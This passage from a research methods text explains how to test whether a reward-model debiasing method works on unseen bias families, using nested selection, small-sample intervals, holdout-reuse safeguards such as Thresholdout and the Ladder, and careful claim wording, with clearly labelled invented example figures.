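With only six families, a single split might leave two for the final test. Nested selection hides each family in turn, so all six can be used for testing, provided that the researcher repeats the whole selection procedure each time. If the method trains on data about the families, the researcher must also remove the hidden family's data from training.

The idea comes from cross-validation, and *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces it to the statistician Stone, who called it "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice". Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed why it is needed. They generated datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 random features and two classes that did not differ, so no classifier could have a true error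 below 50%. When they tuned a classifier by cross-validation, the cross-validated error of the best setting averaged 37.8%. Nested cross-validation, which repeated the tuning each time it held out a sample, gave 54.2%. They attribute the slight overestimate to training on 39 samples instead of 40.

The next table applies nested selection to the six families. The numbers are invented and show gains over the ordinary model, in percentage points, for a debiasing method with two possible strengths. In each rotation, the rule picks the strength with the higher average gain on the other five families.

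| Hidden family | Gain at weak setting | Gain at strong setting | Setting chosen on the other five | Gain that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +11 | +9 | Strong | +9 |
| Formatting | +8 | +6 | Strong | +6 |
| Jargon | +2 | +1 | Strong | +1 |
| Sycophancy | −2 | +3 | Weak | −2 |
| Expressed confidence | +5 | +4 | Strong | +4 |
| Answer position | 0 | +4 | Weak | 0 |
| Average | +4.0 | +4.5 | | +3.0 |

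When sycophancy is hidden, the gains on the other five families add up to 26 points at the weak setting and 24 at the strong one. The rule therefore picks the weak setting, which loses 2 points on sycophancy.

A common mistake is to choose the setting with the best average across all six rotations and report that average. Here the researcher would choose the strong setting and report a gain of 4.5 points instead of 3.0. That choice depends on the sycophancy and answer-position scores, and without either of them the researcher would have chosen the weak setting. The 4.5-point gain is therefore not a held-out result, even though every family had a turn as the hidden one.

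Either setting would have averaged more than 3.0 points if it had been fixed in advance. Searching lowered the gain in this example because five families were too few to identify the better setting reliably. Reporting only the winning setting's average hides this weakness.

Shared settings can inflate a result even when no test data is reused. Cawley and Talbot criticized the median shortcut, which reuses the median settings from five searches. This shortcut still underestimated the error in a simulation where no training set shared any data with a test set.

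The choice of method variant should also be made inside the rotation. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* warns that reporting only the best of 124 classifier variants creates a considerable optimistic bias. In principle, a researcher can treat the variant as one more setting to tune, but according to the paper, this takes an extremely large amount of computation when each variant has its own settings.

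### Counting bias families instead of pairs

The six gains that count are 9, 6, 1, −2, 4 and 0 points. Their average is 3.0 and their standard deviation is 4.10. With $k$ families, average gain $\bar g$ and standard deviation $s$, the usual 95% interval is

$$\bar g \pm t_{k-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}} = 3.0 \pm 2.57 \times \frac{4.10}{\sqrt{6}}$$

where $t_{k-1}$ is a multiplier from Student's $t$ distribution, which is larger when there are few families. The interval runs from about −1.3 to 7.3, so these results are compatible with no average benefit.

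Now suppose each family has 1,000 test pairs and the researcher treats all 6,000 as independent. With accuracies near 70%, the standard error of the difference between two separately measured scores is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3/6000}$, or 0.84 points. The interval shrinks to about 3.0 ± 1.6 points, so the gain looks clearly real.

The narrow interval describes how the two models would compare on more pairs from the same six families. An unknown-bias claim is about other families. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, make the same distinction between a fixed set of tasks and the wider population of tasks it represents. Applied to bias families, their formula for the variance of the average is

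$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar g) = \frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}{k}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true gains between families and $\sigma^2$ is the variance from having a limited number of pairs in each. More pairs reduce only $\sigma^2$. In the example, the total variance is 16.8 and the limited number of pairs accounts for about 4.2 of it. Even with unlimited pairs, the interval would be about ±3.7 instead of ±4.3. Doubling the number of families to 12, with the same spread, would narrow it to ±2.6.

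Grouped questions cause the same problem in ordinary benchmarks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for similar results within a group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the naive one. Miller also recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions.

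Clustering alone is not enough when there are only six groups. Miller's formula for paired differences, with the usual multiplier of 1.96, gives an interval from 0.01 to 5.99 for the six families, which just excludes zero. But that multiplier relies on a normal approximation that works well only with many groups. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) warns against using this approximation, which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT), for small samples.

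A sign-flip test doesn't assume a particular distribution. If debiasing made no difference, each family's gain would be as likely to be negative as positive. There are 64 ways to assign signs to the six gains, and 12 of them give an average at least as far from zero as 3.0, so the $p$-value is 0.19. With six families, the smallest possible two-sided $p$-value is 2/64, or 0.03. With five it is 0.06, so the test could not reach the conventional 0.05 level even if every family improved.

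The average gain is also a poor guide to the gain on the next bias. If a seventh family came from the same distribution as the other six, the 95% interval for its measured gain would run from about −8 to 14 points. *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026) similarly reports an average effect of 6.4 points for robot tasks, with a 90% interval from −2.9 to 17.8, but the interval for a new task ran from −17.9 to 41.1.

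A useful check is whether one family produces most of the gain. Without length, the average falls from 3.0 to 1.8. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) proposes such checks to see whether a claim based on an average agrees with the results on individual tasks. It cautions that dependence on a few tasks may just mean the benchmark is diverse.

Even the wide intervals are approximate. They are calculated as if the families were random draws from all possible biases, but researchers chose them because they were easy to notice or measure. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative set of tasks. The six rotations also overlap, since any two share four of the five families used for selection. Cawley and Talbot cite a proof that no unbiased estimate exists for the variance of cross-validation.

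### Protecting a test from repeated use

Good test pairs are expensive, so researchers will want to use the final families more than once. Several safeguards can limit the damage.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Query budget | The researcher may ask for a fixed number of scores | Luck from trying many candidates |
| Reusable holdout | The researcher sees a noisy test score only if it differs clearly from the score on open data | Gradually fitting the particular test pairs |
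| Ladder | The researcher sees a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best | An inflated best score on a leaderboard |
| Private test | An outside group keeps the pairs and scores secret until the end | Training or tuning on the test pairs |
| Fresh pairs | Someone writes new pairs after the researcher has fixed the model | Luck with the old pairs, and memorized answers |

None of these makes one bias stand for another. If every pair tests length, even a perfectly protected score is evidence only about length.

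*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduced the reusable holdout. The paper's algorithm, Thresholdout, controls the researcher's access to the hidden data for each candidate model.

1. Compute the average score on the open data and on the hidden data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus some random noise, return the open score. The researcher learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
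3. Otherwise, return the hidden score with random noise added and deduct one from a budget. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random labels, where no classifier's true accuracy can exceed 50%. The data had 10,000 random features, with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. They kept the features that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined the best 500 into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on an ordinary holdout set was above 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was within the 4-point threshold of the true accuracy.

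For domain generalization, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest this kind of noise as an alternative to limiting queries. For bias tests, though, the open and hidden pairs should come from the same family. If the open pairs tested formatting and the hidden ones tested length, their scores would often differ because the biases differ, and the budget would soon run out.

With the constants in the proof, the formal guarantee also requires about 55 million hidden pairs to keep 100 answers within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence and a budget of 10. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a stricter alternative that gives only yes-or-no answers.

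*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the narrower problem of keeping a leaderboard accurate. Its mechanism shows a new score only if it beats the researcher's best displayed score by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. With a margin of 1 point, a researcher who submits models scoring 70.0, 70.6, 71.4 and 71.9 will see 70.0, 70.0, 71.4 and 71.4. A version that needs no tuning sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the new model and the one with the best displayed score.

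Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against a deliberate attack. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. On an ordinary leaderboard based on 4,000 hidden labels, the combined answers scored far above chance, but on the other 8,000 labels they did no better than chance. The Ladder largely prevented this inflation. It also produced almost the same rankings as the original leaderboard when Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions from a competition on the website Kaggle.

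The Ladder protects less well when a participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Research groups that share their results are in a similar position. The Ladder is also designed to reveal large improvements, so a researcher would immediately learn from it that a much stronger penalty works better on length.

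### Reporting blind and oracle results together

After recording the blind result, a researcher can repeat the selection with access to the final families. For this oracle result, they should choose settings on half of each family's pairs and report accuracy on the other half, so that luck with particular pairs doesn't inflate the score. The difference between the two results estimates the value of target information.

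In the six-family example, choosing the better strength separately for each family would raise the average gain from 3.0 to 5.5 points. The baseline should be selected the same way. For example, the ordinary model might average 60.0% under blind selection and 61.0% under oracle selection.

| Model | Blind selection | Oracle selection | Value of target information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.0 | 61.0 | +1.0 |
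| Debiased | 63.0 | 65.5 | +2.5 |
| Gain from debiasing | +3.0 | +4.5 | |

A paper would report a gain of 5.5 points if it compared the debiased model under oracle selection with the ordinary model under blind selection. Only the 3.0-point gain is evidence for a claim about unknown biases. The oracle column indicates how much a developer might gain by collecting pairs that test for a known bias.

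Publishing the results for every penalty weight also lets readers see whether the effect grows with the weight. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* recommends showing that it does. If it doesn't, the gain may come from something else, such as a lucky run.

### Costs and objections

The most obvious objection is the amount of computing required. With 20 settings, three seeds and two methods, the search takes 120 training runs. Rotation doesn't have to add many more if the bias families aren't used in training. The researcher can train the 120 models once, score them on every family, and have a program apply the written rule in each rotation while the scores stay hidden. Only the winning settings then need new runs. If the debiasing method does train on the families, its 60 runs must be repeated in each of the six rotations, which brings the total to 420 runs, including the baseline's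 60.

Cawley and Talbot answered the same objection in 2010. They noted that the median shortcut dated from when computers were much slower, and that they had run all their own experiments on a single workstation. Reward models are much larger, so this reply is weaker today, but a smaller search with proper nesting is still better evidence than a large search without it. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* reduces the computation by resampling stored predictions instead of training more models. For an unknown-bias claim, a researcher would have to resample whole families, and six may be too few for this to work well. The statistics themselves take little computation, and *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, calculates paired and clustered intervals.

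Another objection is that six families can rarely prove anything. With the average and spread in the example, a researcher would need ten families for the 95% interval to exclude zero. Splitting the length family into padding, repetition and long introductions wouldn't help much, because a method probably affects all three in similar ways. But having too few families is a reason to make a weaker claim, not to count pairs instead. If researchers publish the gain for each family, others can combine results from several studies.

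The families are already in the literature, so knowledge of them may have shaped the method itself. This is the hardest objection to answer, and the protocol cannot undo that influence. An outside group can reduce the problem by choosing the final families and keeping them secret until the researcher has fixed the method.

A better test would use a bias that nobody had described when the researcher fixed the method. He and colleagues' explainer could help find one. They trained on answers rewritten to contain the biases it found, but a researcher could save such answers for the final test. Searching a separate reward model for biases would be fairer than searching only the ordinary one, because a test made only of the ordinary model's weaknesses would favor the debiased model.

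### What each design allows a paper to claim

A claim should state what information the researcher used and which biases they tested. These examples use the invented results for the six families.

| Design | Wording that the result supports |
|---|---|
| The method trains on labels for length | "The method reduces length bias when trained with length labels." |
| The method uses no length labels, but the researcher tunes it on length pairs | "The method reduces length bias when tuned on length pairs." |
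| The researcher tunes on other families and tests once on length | "With no length data in training or tuning, the method gained 9 points on our length test." |
| Nested selection over six families | "Across six bias families, each hidden in turn, the average gain was 3.0 points (95% interval −1.3 to 7.3), with a loss of 2 points on sycophancy." |
| Test on a bias found after the researcher fixed the model | "The method gained [number] points on a bias discovered after we had fixed the model." |

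Researchers who say their training uses no list of biases, as Srivastava and colleagues do, should also report which data they used to choose the settings and the variant.
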